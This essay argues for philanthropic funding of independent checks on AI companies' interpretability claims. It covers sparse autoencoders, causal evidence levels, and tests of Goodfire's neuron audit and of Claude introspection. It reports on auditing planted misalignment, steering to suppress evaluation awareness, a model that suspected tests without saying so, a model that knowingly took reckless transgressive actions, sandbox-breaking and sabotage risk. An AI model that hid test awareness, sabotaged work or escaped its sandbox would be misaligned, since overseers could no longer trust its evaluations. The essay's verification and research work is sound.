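# Independent verification of AI companies' interpretability claims as a role for philanthropy

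## What AI companies claim about their models' insides, and who pays to check

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The field exists because nobody writes those computations by hand. Engineers design a training process that sets billions of numerical parameters, and the resulting model can, for example, debug a program using steps that its makers did not choose and mostly do not know. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

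Philanthropy paid for part of the early university and nonprofit work in this field. One of the funders was Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving (2025). Teams inside AI companies then outgrew the grant-funded groups, helped by private access to the most capable models and far larger computing budgets. Company and grant-funded researchers still work together. Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of a philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, and the review's 29 authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

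If companies now fund most of the prominent interpretability research, a philanthropic grant for more of the same kind may have little counterfactual value, meaning that it may achieve little that would not have happened without it. A grant to check the companies' results may have more, since a company has weak reasons to pay outsiders to overturn its own findings. Whether checking is the best thing philanthropy can add is disputed, and the answer depends on what there is to check.

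### From activations to audits

A language model reads text in small pieces and, at each layer of its network, computes a long list of numbers for each piece, called activations. When a model reads "The ferry passed under the bridge", the word "bridge" might become a list of several thousand numbers in one of the middle layers. Sharkey and colleagues recount that a single unit in the network, called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things, although early researchers hoped each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing.

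Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that they say each stand for one concept. If *h* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction of length one, the dot product *d·h* measures how strongly *h* points in that direction. If *d·h* is high for sentences about bridges and near zero for everything else, researchers might label the direction "bridge".

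The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*s are the dictionary's directions, and the *f*s are their strengths, nearly all zero for any given word. Training penalises the gap between *h* and its reconstruction, and also penalises using too many features at once. For "bridge" the sum might contain one feature for bridges, another for boats, and an error term for whatever the dictionary misses. Training does not tie features to names. A person or another model proposes a name afterwards by looking at the texts on which a feature is strong. In October 2023 Anthropic used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, according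 to its interpretability team's website, Transformer Circuits Thread.

A circuit is a set of connected model components said to carry out a particular behaviour. For example, a competent model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A circuit for this task might contain components that register the repeated name and others that copy the name that appears only once. Real circuits can be much stranger. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

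Researchers test whether a component affects a model's output through interventions, in which they remove, replace or add to an activation during a run and see how the output changes. For example, they might set the "bridge" feature to zero and check whether the model still writes about bridges. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, provides weaker evidence. One could collect activations from a thousand true and a thousand false sentences and fit a rule that separates them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that it may pick up a correlation that the model never uses. Interventions can also mislead, because changing one part can disturb the model in ways unrelated to that part's normal function. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists this as one reason a component's causal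 importance can remain uncertain.

An alignment audit looks for hidden or harmful goals or behaviour in a model. Auditors can practise on a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a subtle misalignment and worked hard to hide it. Human investigators found the misalignment and traced its cause.

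### Three claims, and what each would justify

Most of what companies publish with these tools comes down to one of three claims.

The simplest claim is that a feature means what its label says. If this holds for a feature labelled "deception", a company can monitor the feature while the model runs and raise an alarm when it activates strongly. If the label is wrong, the alarm detects something else. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A unit in such a model could appear to detect fish in every photograph in the test set but fail to respond to fish in an aquarium.

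A second kind of claim is that a circuit accounts for a behaviour. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it closely matches what the model computes, and complete, meaning that it includes every component that matters to the behaviour. An explanation that was both would justify predictions about untested inputs and show engineers where to make a repair. But an explanation can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, it may describe one route the model really uses to reach an answer but miss a backup route. Repairing the first route may then leave the behaviour in place.

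The third claim is that an audit found what was hidden. This is easy to verify on a model organism, because the researchers who planted the flaw know what it is. A company wants to go further and infer that if the method caught planted flaws but found nothing serious in a different model, whose flaws nobody knows, then that model probably has no serious flaws. That inference would justify releasing the model or giving it wider access to the company's own systems. This is the most ambitious of the three claims because it assumes that the method's detection rate on planted flaws carries over to natural ones in a more capable model.

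### Interpretability in a company's safety judgement

Anthropic used such claims in its February 2026 report. The report assesses, among other dangers, the chance that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, would sabotage the organisations using it. Anthropic rated the resulting risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible".

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation to inform that judgement. In the model's system card (the document that accompanies a release), Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among the practical tools. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, and an attribution graph maps which features influenced which others on a given input. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that such an investigation would have caught coherent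 misaligned goals that were active in a wide range of contexts. It did not think the work was likely to catch misalignment that appeared only in contexts the researchers had not studied.

Anthropic also used interpretability to address what it names as the biggest challenge for its assessment, which is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The company ran most of what it calls its load-bearing evaluations both with and without steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the model's activations to inhibit features that might lead it to believe it is in a test. This method depends on a claim about what those features mean. If the vectors inhibit something else, such as a habit of remarking on odd prompts, the two sets of runs could agree closely without showing how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real.

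Anthropic says its safety argument depends on its alignment findings for most of the eight routes to catastrophe that it considers. For three of these routes, it counts the model's lack of any inclination to sabotage as a strong mitigating factor. For two of those three (quietly poor work on safety research, and sabotage of decisions within governments), it rates monitoring and related safeguards as weak, so the argument relies mainly on the finding that the model has no such inclination. Anthropic says it cannot yet establish this by studying the model's internal states alone and must also use evidence from training, behaviour, capabilities and earlier models. An error in the interpretability work would therefore weaken the argument but not invalidate it.

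A small calculation gives a sense of the size of such an error. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a model has a broad hidden goal, and let *s* be the chance that an investigation would find it. If the investigation never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the chance that the goal is there anyway is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* is 5% and *s* is 95%, a clean result lowers the risk to about 0.26%. If *s* is 50%, the risk falls only to about 2.6%, ten times as high. These inputs are invented for illustration, and Anthropic does not put a percentage on its "likely". Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, a separate method that examines what a model says and does, caught 7 of 10 planted quirks in an older, weaker Claude model without human help. That result gives some indication of what auditing can do, but it is a poor estimate of *s* for an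 interpretability team examining a stronger model.

Anthropic continued to rely on interpretability evidence through 2026. In April, interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. In June, Anthropic concluded from interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 that the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. By November the company had released Mythos 5.2, which more often voiced suspicion of being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Anthropic still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as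 low, based partly on interpretability evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, notes that Anthropic considered the part of its risk argument that rests on the alignment assessment to be weaker for this model, but held that other evidence was enough to support the conclusion.

### Four ways to check

Outsiders can test such claims through reproduction, replication, stress tests or critique. Writers in the field use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely, so a funder reading a proposal should check what the applicants plan to hold fixed.

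Reproduction means rerunning a study with the same model, data and method. It catches coding mistakes, lucky runs and conclusions that the numbers do not support. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an evaluation tool that reran interpretability studies carried out by AI research agents. In one study, the rerun found an overlapping circuit, but the circuit's correlation score was 0.72 instead of the original 0.66, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. In another, the agent had written that its evidence "strongly supports" the conclusion, although it had measured circuit performance of −4.2%. Because AI agents produced these studies, the cases are not evidence of error rates in company papers. Reproduction also cannot show that a claim is true, since a rerun will lack any necessary control that the original study lacked.

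Verification also requires the original materials. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, even if they don't release code. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reprints the checklist. Companies can publish their work without answering that question. Anthropic's team says on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it would once have submitted its articles to Distill, an online journal, but set up its own website with Distill on hiatus.

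Replication means testing the same claim on a new model, new data or a fresh implementation. It often suits outsiders better because they can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. Outside groups did this with Anthropic's global workspace paper. A successful replication shows that a finding is more than an accident of one model or one team's code. A failed one is harder to interpret, because the original claim may be false, the new model may really differ, or the replicators may have done the work badly. Quality criteria help identify poorly done replications. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for interpretability research and tests it on 16 recent papers, grades each attempt on whether training and test data stay separate, whether every reported result traces back to an actual experiment, and whether causal claims rest on genuine interventions.

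A stress test checks the claim under conditions, baselines or controls that the original study did not use. For the "bridge" feature, one might try sentences about dental bridges, or remove a random direction of the same size. If removing the random direction changes the output just as much, the original intervention showed little about bridges. A stress test can refute a claim or show where it stops holding, so it is usually more useful to a sceptical reader than a rerun. Passing one shows only that the claim held under the conditions tested, so the value of a pass depends heavily on who chose those conditions and how hard they tried to refute the claim.

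Critics can check the reasoning and reporting behind a claim without running new experiments. *Position* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers, including two of Anthropic's on sparse autoencoders, for whether they disclose the assumptions that their causal claims need. This kind of audit costs little and can expose gaps that rerunning the experiments would not, but an author may leave an assumption unstated and still be right. Critics can go further when a company gives them non-public information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used such material from Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But that section concerned AI systems speeding up research, and the review did not cover the interpretability evidence.

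Critics who work from public documents can check less. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. For that card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the safety results. A critic can see from the system card that the estimate is missing, but producing it would take experiments on the model itself.

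## Choosing a claim and stating what would refute it

Outsiders could never check every interpretability result that companies publish, and many claims are too vague to fail a test. "The model represents refusal in layer 20" might mean that a classifier can predict refusals from that layer, that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, or that the model would have answered one particular request if the layer had been different. Each reading needs different evidence, so a checker has to choose one before running any tests.

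### Three levels of causal claim

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates these readings using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal, where a model declines to help with a harmful request.

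Association is about what predicts what. Researchers record activations *h* while a model handles many prompts, note which prompts it refuses, and ask whether the activations help to predict refusal:

*p*(refusal | *h*) ≠ *p*(refusal)

A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might register violent vocabulary, and that signal then affects both the probed layer and whether the model refuses.

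Intervention is about what happens when someone changes the activations. Researchers replace *h* with a chosen value *h*′, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare

*p*(refusal | do(*h* := *h*′)) with *p*(refusal)

The "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of letting the earlier layer determine it. If refusals become much more common, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. But other components might have the same effect, so the researchers have not found *the* refusal mechanism. They also don't yet know whether their change would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

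A counterfactual is about a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on one prompt, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? This narrow question is fairly tractable because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. But the answer covers only that run. To extend it to other prompts, or to say that the model could not have refused without a given component, researchers need an explicit account of which parts of the computation depend on which and what stays fixed during the change. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without data in which someone has controlled the relevant variables.

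The evidence for feature labels is usually correlational. Researchers typically test whether a description such as "deception" predicts when the feature is active on new text, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to deceive. Steering provides causal evidence. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, researchers can use it to control politeness, but the same direction may also represent formality or caution.

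### How often wording exceeds evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how often papers make stronger claims than their methods support. They chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, covering the main types of interpretability method but without formal stratification. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from the papers and gave each claim two ratings from 1 to 3. The method rating was 1 for a probe, 2 for removing a component or steering, and 3 for methods such as tests of necessity. The wording rating was 1 for verbs like "predicts", 2 for "mediates", and 3 for "encodes", "computes" or the phrase "the circuit". The gap was the wording rating minus the method rating, or zero if that was negative. For example, a claim that a model "encodes" a concept, based on a probe, had a gap of two.

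Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so lack of space does not explain the gaps.

The figure depends on how one reads conventional phrases, since "the circuit" may mean "the circuit we found". Twelve claims had a gap only because of phrases like this, and counting them as gap-free lowers the rate to 47.0%. The authors conclude that the true range is 47–54%, which looks too narrow because Claude Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of the same claims when it rated them again through an automated pipeline with a fixed prompt.

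Seven language models rated every claim, and their agreement was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for method and 0.56 for wording, against a threshold of 0.6 set beforehand. In just under half of cases, all seven models agreed on whether a claim had a gap. The models may also share mistakes, because they were trained on much of the same literature. Of the 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

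The authors say the gap reflects the field's lack of shared terminology and does not show that findings are unreliable. Their raters gave "may encode" the same wording rating as "encodes", so the study measures what a hurried reader or a policymaker might conclude, rather than what the researchers believed. One paper that helped calibrate the ratings described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, wording that went beyond what its methods supported, but several groups have replicated its findings.

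It would be very useful to know whether strongly worded claims fail more often. The study's coding scheme included replication status, with evidence from citations, code repositories and forum posts. But its key findings give no replication rate, and the authors disabled the part of their analysis script that would have tabulated the results. A funder therefore shouldn't treat a gap as a sign that a claim is false, but can use it to identify the missing experiment.

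### Predictions written down beforehand

Precise wording makes a claim's meaning clear, but people can still disagree afterwards about whether the evidence was good enough. They can avoid some of these disagreements by writing down in advance what they expect and what would count as success.

On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, each with a probability. The paper came out on 21 May, and Casper, posting as scasper (2024), scored it in *EIS XIII*. An achievement to which he had given probability *p* earned the paper 1 − *p* if it succeeded and −*p* if it did not. He judged that the paper managed three of the ten, for a total score of −0.74. The total equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so he must have expected 3.74 achievements on average.

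A negative score means only that the paper did a bit less than one informed reader expected. As a commenter pointed out, a profitable company's share price also falls when its profits are lower than expected. Casper's forecasts were good in another sense, since the outcomes that occurred were exactly the ones he had thought more likely than not.

The predictions were more useful for showing exactly where people disagreed. scasper gave the paper credit for a proof of concept on a useful type of task, but not for *competitively* finding and removing a harmful behaviour. Zack_M_Davis asked whether Anthropic's steering examples weren't already a practical task. scasper replied that they were why he had given credit for the proof of concept. To show competitiveness, he wanted Anthropic to start from a list of edits chosen in advance and compare SAEs with other ways of making them. He admitted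 that a fair comparison would be hard, because SAEs need so much computing power up front. Aaron_Scher suggested a simpler test which, like scasper's, could have gone against Anthropic. It would hold the features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at a fixed strength and check whether the model's scores on sycophancy benchmarks changed.

Other replies were about how much the paper mattered. Ryan Greenblatt thought the work was useful but systematically overrated, and wanted more effort to measure how much the researchers actually understood. Chris_Leong defended the decision to test whether the method works on larger models, and noted that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the test on larger models. A funder could reasonably support this division of labour.

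scasper also suspected Anthropic of "safety washing", and linked its publicity to a policy memo's claim that interpretability had been solved. Cody Rushing quoted the sentence he thought Casper meant, from a document by the venture capital firm a16z, which said that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. He and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, blamed a16z for this, and Rushing noted that Anthropic's team had been clear that much remained to be done. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought that broad claims in the paper contributed to such misunderstandings. His scoring could not settle the matter, because none of it measured the effects of publicity.

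Casper chose the predictions, set the probabilities and judged the results himself. A funder can improve on this by appointing a separate judge and asking the company, before any results are in, whether it accepts the test as fair.

### A rule for choosing

A funder with a long list of candidate claims can sort them with four questions.

- Does a decision rest on the claim? The decision might be to release a model, to rely on a monitor or to fund a line of research. If nobody would act differently on learning that the claim was false, the check can wait.
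- How far does the wording exceed the evidence? Comparing the two on Pearl's levels shows which experiment is missing. It also helps to compare the range of models that the claim covers with the range that the researchers studied.
- Can outsiders test it? They need the right model or a fair substitute, and a definition precise enough that a result could contradict it.
- Has anyone done so? A good independent test greatly lowers the value of another one, unless the later test would use conditions that the earlier one missed.

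A funder can use the questions about decisions and testability to rule out claims, and the other two questions to rank those that remain. A claim that matters but that outsiders cannot test may justify a grant to negotiate access, but not yet a grant to run experiments.

Testing a claim on a substitute model requires care about which properties should carry over. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways that components in two models may correspond: they may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of parameter space. If a company claims only that its model has a component with a certain function, finding that component in a different layer of another model does not refute the claim.

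### Applying the rule to Goodfire's claim

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup valued at $1.25 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Goodfire is not a frontier laboratory, and the essay centres on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that another company trained.

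Cammarata argues that when a neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, those concepts usually share a theme that people missed. Many researchers believe instead that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata's audit counts poles rather than neurons. A pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's activity. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

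The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% that Cammarata's team reported in 2023, when he was at OpenAI, and it comes from a much larger model. In the earlier project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and the team tested how well each explanation predicted its neuron's activity. Only 5,203 explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variation in that activity. A neuron could easily fail this test and still have one main function. For example, "pointed shapes" might be the right description but predict activity poorly, because the neuron also responds to size and position.

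Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same, but the tools and the criterion have both changed. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much of the improvement comes from better descriptions and how much from an easier test.

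No company is known to have made a safety decision because of Cammarata's claim. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on the essay, describes what a solution to interpretability would allow, such as switching off a model's tendency to deceive and monitoring its internals in real time. It also warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what follows from it. The claim bears more immediately on research budgets, because if most neurons are readable as they are, funders have less reason to pay for tools that first translate activations into something else.

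The wording goes well beyond the evidence. The title covers neural networks in general, but the 90% comes from what Cammarata calls a preliminary audit of one model. "Job" also suggests that a neuron has a role in the model's computation, which the texts that activate it cannot establish alone. Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him.

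Outsiders can test the claim, because anyone can download Qwen3-32B. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the 90% figure yet, and Goodfire had not released its technical companion paper when the essay appeared. Some related support predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. That makes neurons more attractive to study, but a circuit can involve few neurons even if each has several unrelated meanings.

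### What would refute the 90% figure

The essay's best-known example shows why the claim needs a stricter definition. One neuron in InceptionV1, an old image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to test whether such a neuron has a single concept. If the concept is sleekness, then snakes and ferrets should activate the neuron too. Researchers who ran such tests found that only cats and cars activated it. Cammarata now proposes that the shared concept is a V shape, and says the neuron also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

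The claim "this neuron has some unifying concept" is almost impossible to refute, because when one concept is ruled out, someone can propose another. Ruling out sleekness, for example, did not rule out a V shape. A checker can only refute a particular description, written down before the new examples arrive.

To test the 90% figure, a checker could draw 400 poles at random, collect texts for each, including texts that activate it weakly, and split those texts into two sets. One person reads the first set and writes a single short description without using "or". Someone else sees only the description and tries to pick out the activating texts in the second set, which make up half of it. The pole passes if that person is right at least 80% of the time. If 360 poles pass, the estimate is 90%, with a sampling error of about three points. If fewer than 320 pass, the claim fails on this measure.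 These thresholds are only examples, but it is important that everyone agrees on them before the test.

The test also needs decoys, which the checker can make by mixing texts from two unrelated poles. People are good at finding themes, and automated descriptions can score well even on random structure. Suppose that poles with one job always pass and that mixtures pass at a rate *r*. If 90% of all poles pass, the true share with one job is

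(0.9 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If half of the decoys pass, the true share is 80%. If four in five pass, the true share is only 50%, and the headline figure mostly reflects a lenient test.

Even a clear pass would show only that a pole's activity is associated with its description. To test whether the pole does the stated job, the checker would suppress it and see whether the output changes as the description predicts, and changes more than when an equally active pole chosen at random is suppressed. If most poles pass the test on texts but fail this one, the claim should change from "one main job" to "one main trigger".

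None of this would show whether a company can find every dangerous plan in a model. Nanda worries, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Also, if 3% of poles are unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, has 60,000 unexplained poles. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it could be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

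Goodfire's claim is a good candidate for a small, quick grant because the model is public and the test above needs little beyond computing time and careful annotators. The checker should first ask Goodfire to accept the measure, since the test might otherwise refute a definition the company never held. Part of a published risk assessment depends on Anthropic's claim that its steering vectors inhibit a model's belief that it is being tested, so that claim is more important to check. It is also harder to check, because outsiders cannot change Claude's activations without Anthropic's help.

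## Deciding what access the check needs

Negotiating access takes time, and the checker often has to give up some freedom to publish, so it makes sense to ask for the least access that could settle the claim. For example, testing Anthropic's steering vectors doesn't necessarily require on-site access at Anthropic.

### From a downloaded model to a desk in the company

Checkers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. They can read and change every activation, publish everything and let others rerun the work. They can test all three types of claim (about feature labels, circuits and audits) this way if the claim is about a method or language models in general, but they can't check the label on a particular feature of Claude, because that feature exists only in Claude.

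Companies sometimes release their own tools, or replica models that copy one of their test cases. If outsiders use a company's own tool and fail to replicate its result, the company can't use the common excuse that they built a worse version of the method. The claims a tool can test depend on the data it reads. In May 2026 Anthropic donated Petri, a tool it had used to vet its recent Claude models, to a new nonprofit called Meridian Labs, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*. Petri has one model put a target model through scripted scenarios and another score the transcripts for deception and similar behaviour. Outsiders can use it to challenge an audit's conclusion about how a model behaves, but not to check feature labels or circuits, because transcripts contain no activations. They can test an interpretability-based audit method on a replica model with a planted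 flaw, and they could test labels if a company released a dictionary of features for an open model.

With restricted query access, outsiders can send questions to the company's system and get answers back, but they don't get the model itself. The simplest form is ordinary paid use of Claude, which is enough to refute some claims. If a circuit explanation predicts that Claude will get a certain kind of sum wrong, anyone can test the prediction by giving Claude those sums. If an audit concluded that a model lacks some harmful habit, an outsider who elicits the habit has shown that the audit missed it. Failing to elicit it is much weaker evidence that the habit is absent, and the model's text alone provides almost no evidence about whether a feature is labeled correctly.

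Companies decide what the queries can access. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR ran privacy-preserving analyses of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Such analyses could help show whether a behaviour occurs in real use, but the conversations contain nothing about the model's internals. A company could also accept queries that include an intervention. An outsider would submit a prompt and a direction, and the company would add the direction to the model's activations and return the output. This would be enough to compare Anthropic's steering vectors with random directions of the same length, without Anthropic handing over Claude's parameters.

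Researchers working inside the company can test all three types of claim on the model the company uses, if their terms let them read and change activations. They may also learn things they couldn't learn by querying the model, such as how many features the company's researchers examined before choosing the ones in the paper. In return they accept confidentiality, and their readers have to trust them about whatever they can't publish.

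### What a result on an open model implies for Claude

Most outside checks will use open models because those models are free and available now. If outsiders fail to find a reported effect in an open model, that model may be too weak to show it. If they do find it, the company's model may still work differently because it was trained differently.

How much either result should change a funder's mind depends on two probabilities: the chance of seeing the effect in the open model if the claim about the company's model is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Let *T* be the claim and *R* the result. Then

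odds of *T* after the test = odds of *T* before × *p*(*R* | *T*) / *p*(*R* | not *T*)

Take a funder who starts at 50%. Suppose the open model is much weaker, so that the effect would appear in it 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Finding the effect raises the funder's confidence to 75%, but failing to find it lowers it only to 44%. Now suppose the open model is close to the company's, and the two chances are 80% and 20%. The same failure takes the funder down to 20%. I.e., a failure on a weak model is nearly worthless as a refutation, and a funder can find this out before paying by asking applicants to estimate the two chances. (All these inputs are invented.)

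Better experimental design can help distinguish between the two possibilities. Testing several model families guards against a quirk of one developer's training data or methods. Testing a range of sizes within a family shows whether the effect grows with the model. If the effect grows, its absence from the smallest models fits the company's claim. If it stays flat as models get larger, the company has a weak case for arguing that the tested models were too small.

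Matching task difficulty also helps. A weak model may fail because it can't do the surrounding task, and that failure isn't evidence about the mechanism in dispute. For example, a checker looking for a circuit that carries out two-step reasoning could give each model questions it answers correctly about 90% of the time, even if the weaker model's questions are easier. The company can also narrow the gap by running the outsiders' exact protocol on its smaller models.

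### Introspection in Claude

Language models often describe their own thoughts, but they could have learned to do that by imitating human writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, tested whether Claude's descriptions ever depend on what is happening inside it. If models can report their internal states reliably, auditors could learn something by asking them. Lindsey also suggests, more speculatively, that introspection might make more advanced deception possible.

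The method is an intervention called concept injection. A researcher first needs a pattern of activations that stands for a known concept. One way to get it is to take the model's activations on text about, say, the sea and subtract its average activations on other text. Call the result *v*. In a conversation about something else, the researcher adds it to the activations in one layer,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

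where *α* sets the strength, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. In control runs *α* is zero, so a model that reports an injection has given a false positive. The whole design rests on a feature-type claim, since the test makes sense only if *v* really stands for the sea.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of how the effect arises, lists four criteria that Lindsey designed the experiment to meet. Roughly, the model's report must be true (accuracy) and depend on the state it describes (grounding). The influence must run inside the model, not through text it has already written and can reread (internality). The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state (metacognitive representation). This last criterion is the hardest to establish, because an injected "sea" might make the model more likely to say "sea" without the model representing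 anything about itself.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, with a success rate of about 20% across diverse concepts and a false-positive rate of about 0%. The difference between those rates matters more than the 20% itself, because a model that reported an injection in 20% of all runs, controls included, would have detected nothing. The number of control runs also matters, because zero false positives in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

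Lindsey concludes that modern models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness" and warns that injection puts them in a setting unlike training or ordinary use. The conclusion is fairly modest, and the experiment did not investigate the mechanism behind the reports. Outsiders still had to check whether the effect exists elsewhere and whether something simpler explains it.

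*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises 2025 work by Vogel that replicated the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the core finding in Qwen-32B with a stricter protocol, injecting the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. The injection had stopped by the time the model answered, so the model could detect it only through traces in its stored computations about the earlier text.

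They also looked for weaker signals in the scores that a model gives to every possible next word before it produces one. If an injection raises the chance of "yes" from 0.1% to 5%, the model will still almost always answer "no", and a checker who reads only the answers will record a failure.

So far this is evidence from one family, Qwen. The same researchers then tried two larger models, Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, and found signals of introspection in both. But the prompt had opposite effects in the two families. Giving Qwen-32B a document with information relevant to introspection improved its accuracy. In Llama-70B, a document of this kind cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen-72B reached 88.6% with the document and a particular framing of the question. (None of these figures is comparable with Claude's 20%, because the protocols differ.)

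A checker who had tested only Llama-70B, and only with the document, could easily have reported a weak result and attributed it to a flaw in the original claim. These experiments also don't show which way the document would shift Claude's results. The evidence on model size is even weaker. Lindsey suggests that introspection may emerge as models improve in other ways, and Qwen-72B did outperform Qwen-32B in at least one condition, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

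One simpler explanation is that the injected pattern causes the report directly, bypassing any awareness of the state. This is a serious worry about naming the concept but less of a worry about detection, because a pattern for "sea" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an argument that detection is therefore the strongest existing test against bypassing.

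Detection has a different weakness, because the model may be drawing a conclusion from the text in front of it instead of observing its own state. Lederman and Mahowald, in 2026 work that the same paper describes, replicated concept injection in open models and investigated this explanation, called probability matching. The injection would change which text the model predicts, so ordinary text would look unusual, and the model would infer that something is wrong. The two researchers also found evidence that detecting an injection and naming the concept use separate mechanisms. Models could detect that something odd had happened but often made up what the concept was.

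If Claude works the same way, the claim that "Claude notices a thought about the sea" should be weakened to "Claude notices that something is off, and sometimes the right word comes out". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* goes further and argues that, with proper controls, non-anthropomorphic interpretations fit the data better than introspection does. The results on open models make that view more plausible, but they don't settle it for Claude. They establish that the effect is not an accident of Anthropic's code or Claude's training, but they don't test Claude's 20% success rate or its near-zero false positives.

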